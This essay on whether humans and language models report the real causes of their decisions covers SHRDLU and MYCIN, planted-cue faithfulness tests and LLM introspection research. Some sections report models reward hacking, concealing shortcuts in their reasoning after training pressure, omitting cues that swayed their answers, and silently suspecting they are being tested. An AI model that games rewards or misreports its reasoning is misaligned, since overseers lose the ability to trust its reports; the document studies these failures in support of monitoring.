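The evidence fits much better with the conclusion that people have reasons but sometimes misreport them. We should also expect such mistakes if Davidson was right that a reason can cause an action without the agent noticing it. Nobody has shown how often people misreport their reasons outside the laboratory. Most of the experiments concern quick decisions about things that mattered little to the participants, such as stockings and strangers' faces. Someone who has spent months deciding whether to change jobs has attended to many of the considerations, and by Ericsson and Simon's standard can report a good deal about them. Even so, they may be wrong about which consideration decided the matter.

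Misreporting a reason doesn't by itself make a choice less free. If you help a friend out of affection and sincerely say you did it out of duty, you have still responded to a good reason. Freedom is more clearly at risk when an unnoticed influence isn't a reason, or is a reason the person would reject. In experiments by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, people who heard what sounded like someone having an epileptic seizure in another room were less likely to help when more people could hear it. The researchers asked participants "every way we knew how" whether the others had influenced them, and participants persistently said no.

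Many of these people presumably thought they would help anyone in such trouble. If a few silent strangers were enough to keep them in their seats, they were less responsive to the reasons for helping than they believed. If freedom depends on responsiveness to reasons, as some compatibilists hold, they were probably less free in that choice than they would have been alone. (An incompatibilist will care more about whether the choice was determined than about whether they knew what determined it.) In this modest sense, people are only partly free, and how free they are varies from one choice to another. As Nisbett and Wilson point out, people who knew about such an influence would try to resist it. Someone who has read about Latané and Darley's experiments may be more likely to get up and help.

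## When a program explains a decision, does it name what produced it?

People can misreport their reasons because they can explain a decision without consulting whatever produced it. A programmer can avoid this problem by having a program record what it does and answer questions from that record. Some well-known programs of the 1970s worked this way.

### Answers from a record

Terry Winograd, an American computer scientist, wrote a program called SHRDLU at MIT around 1970. It controlled a robot arm in a simulated world of coloured blocks and pyramids, and people could type orders and questions to it in ordinary English. To carry out an order, the program broke it into goals and smaller goals. It also stored the goal each action was meant to achieve.

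Suppose a green pyramid is sitting on a red cube, and someone tells SHRDLU to put the red cube on a blue block. The arm can't lift a cube with something on top of it, so the program adopts the goal of clearing the cube and moves the pyramid to the table. Then it moves the cube. In simplified form, its record would look like this:

| What the program did | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Picked up the green pyramid | To clear the red cube |
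| Cleared the red cube | To put it on the blue block |
| Put the red cube on the blue block | To carry out the person's order |

If the person asks why it picked up the pyramid, SHRDLU finds that entry and replies that it was to clear the red cube. If the person then asks "Why did you do that?", the program takes "that" to mean clearing the cube, goes down one line and replies that it wanted to put the cube on the blue block. If asked again, it replies that the person told it to, and it can't give a further reason because its record ends with the order.

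The exchange resembles one with Anscombe's man at the pump, who answers each "Why?" with the next thing he is trying to do. SHRDLU's answers are accurate by construction, because the program looks up the same stored goals that directed the arm. If the pyramid had already been on the table, the program would not have adopted the goal of clearing the cube, so the arm would not have moved the pyramid and the program would have had no such goal to report.

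Whether a program's explanation names what produced its decision depends on where the explanation gets its information. Writing the program by hand isn't enough, because the explaining loan machine could be entirely hand-written and its module still couldn't read the sum that decided Maya's application.

### MYCIN's rules

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating serious bacterial infections. It used several hundred rules based on specialists' advice. Under one rule, if an organism is round, grows in chains and holds a particular stain, there is evidence of strength 0.7 that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN worked backwards from the conclusion being tested. To decide whether an organism was a streptococcus, it searched for rules that could establish this and checked their conditions by using more rules or asking the doctor.

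When MYCIN prompted the doctor to say whether the organism grew in chains, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply, the conditions it had already established, and the conclusion it would draw if the rest were true. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that had this conclusion as one of its conditions. After MYCIN reached a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see which rules had led to it, then use HOW again to see how the program had established each of their conditions.

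Several rules might support one conclusion. MYCIN combined two strengths *x* and *y* by the formula *x* + *y*(1 − *x*), so rules of strength 0.7 and 0.4 gave 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. When asked HOW, it listed both rules. We can check this answer as we checked the loan machines, by deleting the weaker rule and running the case again. The result falls to 0.7, so that rule contributed.

The computer scientist William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that its explanations left out much of what the students needed. His 1983 paper *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* discusses a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule, but the program didn't include the reason for it, which is that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can also tell when to break the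 rule, for instance if a child may die and no other drug will work.

Another rule treated alcoholism as evidence that certain bacteria were causing a patient's meningitis, but only if the patient was over 17. The specialists included the age condition so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic, not for any medical reason. MYCIN displayed it in the same way as any other condition, so a student could easily have taken it for a medical fact.

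The rule about tetracycline did produce MYCIN's decision, and the program reported it correctly, so Clancey's objection does not show that MYCIN's explanations were unfaithful. MYCIN could give the rule, which was something like its motivating reason, but not the normative reason for the rule. The programmers could have made it print a sentence about teeth whenever it used the rule. Doctors would have learned more from this, but the program would still have withheld the drug from the dying child, because the sentence would not have affected its decisions.

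### Why language models are different

Language models tend to have the opposite strength. If we ask one why a six-year-old shouldn't have tetracycline, it will probably mention the drug's effect on teeth. But this doesn't show that the model advised against the drug for that reason. It may have learned from its training text that doctors avoid giving tetracycline to children, and separately learned what doctors write when asked why.

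A neural network's developers can't simply have it print the rule it followed, as MYCIN did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

The model produces its explanation through a further computation, which could use information about how it reached its answer. It can still read the original question and use numbers it computed while reading it. The speaking half of P.S.'s brain lacked comparable information because it had never received the picture of snow. But the model could also start from the answer and work out what would make a good case for it.

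So we can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by how good it sounds. In 2020, the computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg urged researchers to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. For example, a model's explanation for advising against tetracycline could be medically sound but misstate what led the model to give that advice.

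### Planting a cause

To measure faithfulness, researchers need an independent way to know what produced a decision. The simplest is to supply the cause themselves. They ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it. Psychologists used much the same method on the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings.

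Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step before answering multiple-choice questions. In one version, they began with several worked examples, ordering the options so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question and wrote reasoning that made (A) look correct. Across 13 tasks, such cues reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percent. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the answer the cue pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue.

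In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to models trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Their cues included a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, and information hidden in the formatting of the question. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. Both rates are far higher than one in 426, although the two studies used different cues and questions. Even so, someone who read the reasoning would usually not have learned what changed the answer.

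A planted cue tests only whether an explanation leaves out something that mattered. An explanation can also cite something that made no difference, as the loan machine did when it mentioned how often Maya had moved house. To detect this, Katie Matton and colleagues checked whether the considerations a model's explanations cite are the ones that change its answers when altered. Reasoning that comes before the answer can be tested more directly. Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same whatever they change, the model probably didn't rely on the reasoning.

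### The expert who was always wrong

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used a planted cue to study the explanations models give after answering. The experiment used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. Each began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option.

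Models sometimes choose a wrong option without any help, so Eftekharizadeh also asked every question without the expert and calculated the difference:

effect of the cue = P(answer is X, with the cue) − P(answer is X, without it)

For example, if a model chose the relevant wrong option on 22 of every 100 questions without the cue and on 90 with it, the effect would be 68 percentage points. The follow-up question was "Why did you choose (X)?", and the prompt supplied "Because" for the model to continue.

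The table gives the results for three small models whose weights, or adjustable numbers, anyone can download. The number at the end of each name is roughly how many billions of weights the model has.

| Model | Effect of the cue on answers (percentage points) | Explanations that credited the expert | When the model had followed the expert | When it had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% | 1.84% | 1.12% |
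| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% | 3.12% | 16.70% |

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, was harder to mislead. The expert changed the model's answer on 29.7 percent of questions, and the model credited the expert in its explanations in no more than 1.8 percent.

Qwen3-8B had the highest overall rate of mentioning the expert among the four models, but it did so more often when it had not followed the expert. The follow-up question always presented the expert's answer as the model's own choice, even when the model had chosen something else. When Qwen3-8B had followed the expert, it said so only about 3 percent of the time. A mention is evidence of influence only if mentions are more common when the expert did influence the answer, and for this model they were less common.

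Eftekharizadeh used a program to search the explanations for phrases that referred to the expert, and a reader then checked every match by hand. For Qwen3-1.7B, 35 of the 41 matches did refer to the expert. The other six came from a set of questions that were themselves about a specialist. Wider searches of all 8,464 explanations from the four models found only eight mentions that the program had missed, seven of which had been cut off just before the word that would have identified them.

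The cut-off matters more than those seven cases suggest. Each explanation ended after 48 tokens, about 35 words. A model that would have mentioned the expert in its third sentence was counted as not mentioning the expert, and searching the shortened text could not reveal this.

The wording of the follow-up question may also have lowered the figures. When a teacher asks a pupil "Why did you choose C?", the teacher usually wants a proof that C is right. A pupil who copied C from a friend can answer by working out a proof, without saying how they came to write C. Much of the text that language models learn from must contain exchanges like this, so some of the explanations may have been defences of the answer rather than false accounts of how it was produced. That partly excuses the explanations, but it doesn't help anyone who relies on them to find out what influenced an answer.

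The models may still have had a reason for their answers. An expert's opinion is normally a good reason to believe something, and the models responded to it strongly. Their failure to mention it is more surprising than the shoppers' failure to mention position, since "because an expert said so" would have been a true and respectable explanation.

### Unmentioned or unused?

Suppose a model follows the expert, answers C, and explains that C is the only option that fits the dates in the question. It may have based this explanation only on the question and the letter C, in which case it would have explained C the same way without the expert. Or the expert's opinion may have affected the explanation without being mentioned, perhaps by making the model more likely to overlook a date that didn't fit. Eftekharizadeh points out that a transcript can't show whether an unmentioned cause affected the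 explanation.

If the expert's opinion never reaches the computation that writes the explanation, pressing the model for its real reasons will be as useless as questioning the loan machine's module. If the opinion does reach that computation, the model only has to put it into words, and further training might teach it to do that.

Eftekharizadeh therefore altered a model's internal representation of which option the expert had named, for instance from C to D, while the model explained its answer. The result counted as evidence only if the explanation moved towards what it would have been if the expert had named D, and moved further than it did after a similar alteration that carried no information about the expert. Without this second requirement, any disturbance that changed the explanation would count as evidence.

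One method was to interfere with different parts of the network and see which mattered. In an earlier trial with another kind of cue, 24 of a model's 476 components accounted for 91 percent of the cue's effect on its answer, so the method can locate a strong influence. It was much less successful with explanations. The most important components had 1.85 times the effect of comparable components chosen at random, below the minimum ratio of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had required. Some parts of a network are needed to write any fluent sentence, so they will seem important whether or not they carry information about the expert.

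Another method was to copy internal numbers from the computation of the answer into the computation of the explanation. This shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the study's scale. Copying numbers from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting numbers from another computation rather than from what those numbers represented.

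The main method used the fact that a network represents each token it has read as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as an arrow *h* in a space with many dimensions. Eftekharizadeh found the direction *v* in which this arrow typically moves when the expert names D instead of C. These directions were very reliable. In the three main models, they accounted for between 94 and 97 percent of the relevant variation, even on questions that had played no part in calculating them. The next step was to erase whatever part of *h* lay along *v*:

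*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *v* has length 1, and *h* · *v* measures how far *h* extends in the direction of *v*. In two dimensions, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), then *h* · *v* is 3 and *h*′ is (0, 4), which is *h* without its component along *v*.

Eftekharizadeh measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. A score of 1 would mean that the edit changed them as much as really changing the expert's opinion does. The largest score, in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.0028. This effect was small but statistically clear, and it was larger than the effect of a random direction with similar geometry.

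A stricter comparison undermined this result. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, then calculated a new direction by the same procedure. This direction should have contained nothing about the expert's choice, yet erasing it produced 61 to 76 percent of the original effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance to reject any result if the control might reproduce half or more of it. In Qwen3-1.7B the original edit had no detectable effect, and in Qwen3-8B the best result was about 0.01 percent of the natural effect.

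Llama-3.2-1B did pass one version of the test, in which the edit replaced the information about the expert instead of erasing it. But this edit was about three times as large as the one made with scrambled labels and about twelve times as large as the random one. A larger edit may have a larger effect whatever information it changes, so this result is hard to interpret.

These results don't establish that the explanations ignored the expert. The edits affected one position in the text at a time, along one direction, and a network could use the information in a more complicated way. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer of the network where the expert's choice was easiest to read. That tends to be an early layer, close to the words themselves, and may not be where the model uses the information. The comparison also changes two things at once. If the answer stays at C while the expert's opinion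 changes from C to D, the expert goes from agreeing with the answer to disagreeing with it. An explanation that changed as a result might be responding to the disagreement and not to which option the expert named.

The experiments do rule out one tempting argument, which is that a model must know why it answered as it did because researchers can find the cause represented inside it. The expert's choice was about equally easy to read in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but it had less than half as much influence on the smaller model's answers. Information can be present in a network without doing much, so finding it there doesn't tell us that an explanation drew on it. (Whether models can detect their own internal states is a separate question, with experiments of its own.)

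### When models do name the cause

The results of Chen and colleagues suggest that written reasoning quite often reveals a cue, perhaps partly because a model sometimes needs to write in order to use one. A model can follow the remark "the answer is C" without writing anything about it. But if the cue is a puzzle whose solution gives the answer, the model may have to solve it in writing. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when they made cues harder to use, as in the puzzle example, the models' reasoning was much more likely to reveal them.

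This fits Ericsson and Simon's view that people can accurately report the steps they attended to while reaching an answer. Similarly, a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached its answer without it. For easy decisions, the model may not need the reasoning, which can then omit the cause or justify an answer the model had already reached.

Some of the best evidence that models can report what they are doing comes from a training run that made one model less likely to do so. The run involved reward hacking, which means scoring well in training by a shortcut the developers did not intend. For example, a model that is supposed to write a working program might write one that only recognises the tests and prints the expected results. At the start of the run, the model mentioned its shortcut in nearly 89 percent of the cases where it took one.

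### Training on the reasoning itself

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Google wanted to estimate what happens when developers train on a model's written reasoning, so that what the model writes there affects its score.

| | Change during training |
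|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. Suppose it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26 percent rise in signs of shortcuts means it took 1,260 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459.

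If training penalizes reasoning that mentions shortcuts, a model can score better either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them. Here the shortcuts themselves presumably still earned a reward. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so if attempts that used a shortcut without mentioning it scored slightly better than attempts that mentioned it, training would have made unmentioned shortcuts more common, without the model needing to form a plan to deceive anyone.

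In a similar run at Google, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after the model's reasoning was no longer visible in training. This makes it much more likely that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, rather than models simply writing less about their shortcuts as training goes on, perhaps because the shortcuts become routine. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker had found something similar in 2025, when they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating. It went on cheating, but its reasoning revealed less.

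The change in Google's run was only partial, since the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But it shows that the faithfulness of a model's reports can change while its behaviour stays much the same or gets worse. Further training could therefore make the result of a faithfulness test out of date. SHRDLU's reports could not change in this way, because a user's disapproval could not alter the link between an action and its goal.

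Developers who want to learn about shortcuts from a model's reasoning therefore have a good reason not to train on that reasoning. They can still penalise any shortcuts they find in the model's work. Google could tell that unmentioned shortcuts were increasing only because the solutions still showed signs of them.

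## Can a language model observe its own workings?

SHRDLU could report why it had moved a block because Winograd had written a procedure for looking up its stored goals. Nobody has written such a procedure for a language model, but training produces many abilities that nobody planned, and one of them could be introspection, the ability to observe one's own mental states. If so, a model's account of its decisions would deserve more trust than the planted-cue experiments suggest.

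### What would count as introspection?

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. One is privileged access, meaning the model's report must depend on something inside the model that nobody could work out from the input alone. A model that reads a sad poem and then reports that it is representing sadness hasn't shown privileged access, because anyone who had read the poem could have guessed the same thing.

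The other condition is that the report must come from a representation of the model's own state as its own. Everything a language model does depends on its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs, so a report doesn't meet this condition just by drawing on them. When a model judges that a film review is hostile, it uses information in its activations, but the judgment is about the review, not the model.

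Singh and colleagues explain this second condition by comparing two kinds of program. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain and act on descriptions of those values. The silent loan machine is an ordinary program. A reflective version could also detect that it holds a value called "debt" and that one of its instructions doubles this value, and report this to Maya.

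It is hard to test whether a language model observes its own workings, because a much simpler mechanism could produce the same reports. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in a certain layer are unusually large. It might be right nearly every time, but it would work like a smoke alarm that plays a recording of the words "There is a fire". Singh and colleagues would find the evidence stronger if the system recognised several kinds of disturbance, used this information elsewhere (for instance, by giving more cautious answers), and could tell an alteration from the large numbers that usually come with one. They don't offer a decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

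Some philosophers think self-knowledge requires much less. Carruthers holds that people learn what they think by interpreting themselves. Alex Byrne suggests that you can find out whether you believe it will rain just by considering whether it will rain. A language model could plausibly do something similar. Singh and colleagues accept that these weaker accounts are easier to satisfy, but say that people who claim models have "introspective awareness" mean something else.

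If Carruthers is right, the stricter standard requires machines to do something people can't. But self-knowledge by inference can be accurate or inaccurate, so we can still ask whether a model's reports about itself are more accurate than an outsider's guesses.

### Predicting and describing one's own choices

In 2024 Felix Binder and colleagues trained language models to predict features of their own answers. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of its answer to a question without first giving the answer. The models predicted their own behaviour better than a different model did, although the other model had the same information about that behaviour.

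As Binder and colleagues pointed out, a model could predict the second letter of its answer by silently computing the answer and reading off that letter. An outsider can't run that computation, so this may be privileged access. But the model would be examining an answer rather than a description of its own state, and it would know only what it was going to say, not why.

In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues came much closer to testing knowledge of reasons. They trained two models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person chose between options of one kind, such as flats, fridges or holidays, each described by five numerical features. The researchers gave each person five random weights between −100 and 100, which set how much each feature counted for or against an option. The models saw 5,000 example choices that followed these weights, but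 never saw the weights.

Because the weights were random, an imaginary buyer might strongly prefer low ceilings or high prices, so common sense was no help in guessing them. The researchers estimated the weights behind the models' new choices, and then asked the models in a separate conversation how heavily they had weighted each feature. Singh and colleagues, who call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, give these correlations:

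| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned weights and the weights behind the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The model's reports and the weights behind its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on examples of accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by models without the training, and the trained models' weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The reports meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard because they were much more accurate than an outsider's guesses. The models without the training served as the outsiders, and their guesses were nearly useless. The trained models made their choices in one conversation and described them in another, so they couldn't have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices.

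Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't given them. The correlation between those reports and the models' choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other. The models had apparently learned something about reporting in general, not just 500 particular numbers.

The reports were still far from complete, since a correlation of 0.54 means they accounted for only about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the models may have retrieved stored facts instead of observing their own workings. While learning to choose for a buyer, a model might have stored the fact that this buyer dislikes high ceilings, then retrieved it when asked. In the same way, people may know that they are usually late without being able to observe what makes them late.

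### Could an outsider do as well?

Siyuan Song and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model introspects only if its reports are more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less, so doing better than one particular outsider isn't enough. They found that some apparent cases of introspection fail this test.

Whether Plunkett's models meet Song's standard depends on what the outsider is allowed to do. Someone who could only read the question would have little evidence of the weights. Someone who could watch the models make several hundred choices could estimate the weights statistically, as the researchers did to find the right answers. Still, a person who knows what they like without watching themselves shop has a way of knowing it that others lack, even if a patient observer would eventually know more. Song's standard seems right for deciding when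 to rely on a model's reports, but perhaps too strict as a definition of introspection.

Some published evidence that models observe their own activations can be explained by the models simply reading the text. Li Ji-An and colleagues had a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and sorted the sentences into two groups according to the model's activations. They then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. It did well, but the groups largely matched whether the sentence described something wrong, which the model could tell just by reading. When Singh and colleagues repeated the test with groups based on an activation pattern unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to what the model would have scored by always giving the more common label.

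Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues studied what happens when a prompt contradicts something a model has learned, for instance by asserting that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the model's activations favoured Paris and how strongly Rome, and asked the model to predict whether each measurement would fall into the low, middle or high group. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier whose only input was a representation of "France" and "Rome" taken before the model had processed them in context.

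| Model | Belief measured | Model's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | What it had learned | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3-70B | What the prompt asserted | 54% | 55% |
| Gemma 3-27B | What it had learned | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3-27B | What the prompt asserted | 42% | 50% |

The classifier wasn't given the false sentence, so it can't have detected any conflict between beliefs. Singh and colleagues suspect it relied on a cue as simple as how common the names are, since facts that a model has encountered often tend to be harder to change. The models may have relied on the same cue.

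### Noticing an inserted concept

A researcher can rule out this sort of guesswork by changing a model's activations while leaving the text alone, as Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did in 2025. He measured the difference between a model's activations when it read about a concept, such as the sea, and its activations for other words. He then added this difference to the activations while the model read something unrelated. In the prompt, he explained that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked the model whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. It rarely reported an injected thought when there was none.

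The text contained no sign of the injection, so this design meets the condition of privileged access, as Singh and colleagues agree. But in Lindsey's experiment, "someone has altered my activations" was true in the same trials as "something unusual is going on". A model that could detect only that something unusual was going on would have scored just as well.

To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials with a misleading prompt and left the activations unchanged. The prompt was a long series of lines such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" and "The key to happiness is sushi". Two of the models they tested, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's result when they had to choose between an injected thought and no injection. Both also often classified the misleading prompt as an injected thought.

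The models did no better when they could also answer that someone had manipulated the text, which weakens one possible defence of this answer, that somebody had, in a sense, put sushi into the model's mind. Although the manipulation was visible at the top of the prompt, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

The models may still be able to introspect despite this result. People sometimes can't tell whether they heard a faint noise or imagined it, though they are aware of the experience either way. Singh and colleagues accept that a model might similarly represent its own state without knowing where the state came from. They conclude only that the reports in Lindsey's experiment may reflect a general sensitivity to anything odd, and they think training could probably teach models to tell the two cases apart.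 Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained a model to detect injections, and it caught 95.5 percent of them with no false alarms.

Yes-or-no questions cause a further problem. Ely Hahami and colleagues found that an injection can make a model more inclined to answer "yes" in general, so some of its correct answers may come from this bias rather than from detecting the injection.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that models can notice a change without being able to identify it. When asked which concept a researcher had injected, the models often guessed common words. This matters for a model's stated reasons, because knowing that something influenced a decision is of little use without knowing what it was.

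Models can also name a concept without having shown that they noticed it. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) started the model's answer with a claim that it had detected an injected thought about a certain word, then checked which word the model ranked as most likely to come next. With "lightning" injected, both models tested, Mamba-3 and Nemotron, ranked "lightning" first. Without the injection, Mamba-3 ranked it 18,967th and Nemotron ranked it 25,338th. Across all the concepts, Mamba-3 ranked the right word first in 49 of 101 cases and Nemotron did so in 93 of 99.

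The paper warns that this does not establish spontaneous detection. The model's answer may not even be a report about an internal state. Pushing a model strongly towards the concept of lightning makes it more likely to write "lightning" wherever the word would fit, and the word fits easily in a sentence that ends by asking for one.

### Looking for the mechanism

Researchers can also look inside a model to see how it produces these reports. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or "none". This format avoids the bias towards "yes", and a model guessing at random among the ten words would be right 10 percent of the time.

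| Model | Named the right word after an injection | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and some results varied greatly with the labels. When the labels were digits in a jumbled order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13 percent of the time. Zou and colleagues also kept only the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the models would probably do worse with concepts chosen at random.

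To find the parts responsible, Zou and colleagues copied numbers from one run of a model into another. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. In each model, the outputs of a group of 32 heads, about 3 or 4 percent of the total, affected whether the model reported a change. Zou and colleagues call these gate heads. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, affected which word the model named.

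If the gate heads' outputs come from a run with an injection at the third word, and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at the seventh, the model usually names the seventh word. If the gate heads' outputs come instead from a run with no injection, the model is much more likely to answer "none", even though the router heads still supply the location. A model can therefore contain the right answer without reporting it.

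This work strengthens the claim that such reports depend on the internal change. When Zou and colleagues wrote the concept words into the text without injecting anything, the models rarely picked out their position, and random changes of the same size didn't produce accurate reports either. The work gives weaker support to the claim that models represent their own states as such, since the gate heads might work like the smoke alarm. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change is a kind of introspection, provided the change does not translate directly into the answer. By that definition their models may well introspect a little, but Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard.

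It may also be quite easy to locate a change. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues had the model OLMo 3 read nine numbered sentences, altered its activations during one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a simple classifier to answer the same question from the model's activations just before it replied. OLMo's developers have published copies of the model from many stages of its training, so Rubin and colleagues could follow how the model's ability and the classifier's developed.

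| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The classifier scored 37.2 percent before any training, when the network's weights were random. An alteration evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network has learned anything, so a model may only need to learn to use that trace to locate the alteration. This wouldn't give it access to the rest of its computation. The test is also sensitive to its settings. The finished model's score dropped to 37.7 percent when the researchers made the alteration a few layers later.

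Half of the alterations in this experiment were in random directions that stood for no concept. OLMo scored 89.6 percent overall, so it must have located at least 79 percent of these. It could apparently locate meaningless alterations, unlike the models Zou and colleagues studied. This may be because Rubin and colleagues made the alterations four times as large as a typical activation. The result fits Lederman and Mahowald's view that noticing a change and knowing its content are separate abilities.

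*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) is the most useful of these studies for our question. It returns to Plunkett's imaginary buyers, such as Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine, and trains Qwen3-32B, a model whose workings anyone can inspect, to make the same sort of choices. The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices. At an early stage, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

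To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of the training from one layer after another. The later model depended on layers about five or six places nearer the start of the network than the earlier model did. They suggest that a model can describe a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing language abilities to use it. Results from a smaller model with 40 layers support this. It normally failed to report its weights accurately, but did much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

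Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair had learned to choose for the same new buyer and did so equally well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to choosing and how much to reporting, and compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The match averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

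This eases the worry that Plunkett's models had merely stored a description of each buyer. If the description were separate from whatever made the choices, we would expect little overlap between choosing and reporting, as we see in the inaccurate reporters. A single stored fact, such as that Gregor hates noise, might still produce both the choice and the report, but then both would at least come from the same source. Atkinson and colleagues use the word "introspection" only for reports that are accurate and that arise from the process they describe. Their definition is weaker than the one Singh and colleagues use, but it probably matters more to someone who wants to know why a machine refused them a loan.

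The finding does not justify trusting models' reports about themselves in general. Versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion weights learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices. The reports tended to list a feature as favouring an option when it counted against it.

### Reading the activations without asking the model

If we can't rely on a model's reports about itself, we can try to translate its activations directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two modified copies of the model. The first receives a list of activations in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short description in English. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the list. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions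 that make the reconstruction more accurate.

The usual measure of success compares the second copy's errors with those of a system that always guesses the average activation:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the average)

If the first error is 3 and the second is 10, the score is 0.7. Three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

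Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. They also suggested that an early version treated some English speakers as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had English translations but the replies did not. In another case, a model ignored a rigged tool's result and repeated its earlier answer. According to the descriptions, it relied on an answer it had already worked out, and a separate method of tracing the computation confirmed this.

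Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the right activations, and that a false description can do this too. Suppose a witness tells the police that the burglar is the retired dentist who lives by the church. If the man was never a dentist but everyone in the village believes he was, the police will still arrest the right person.

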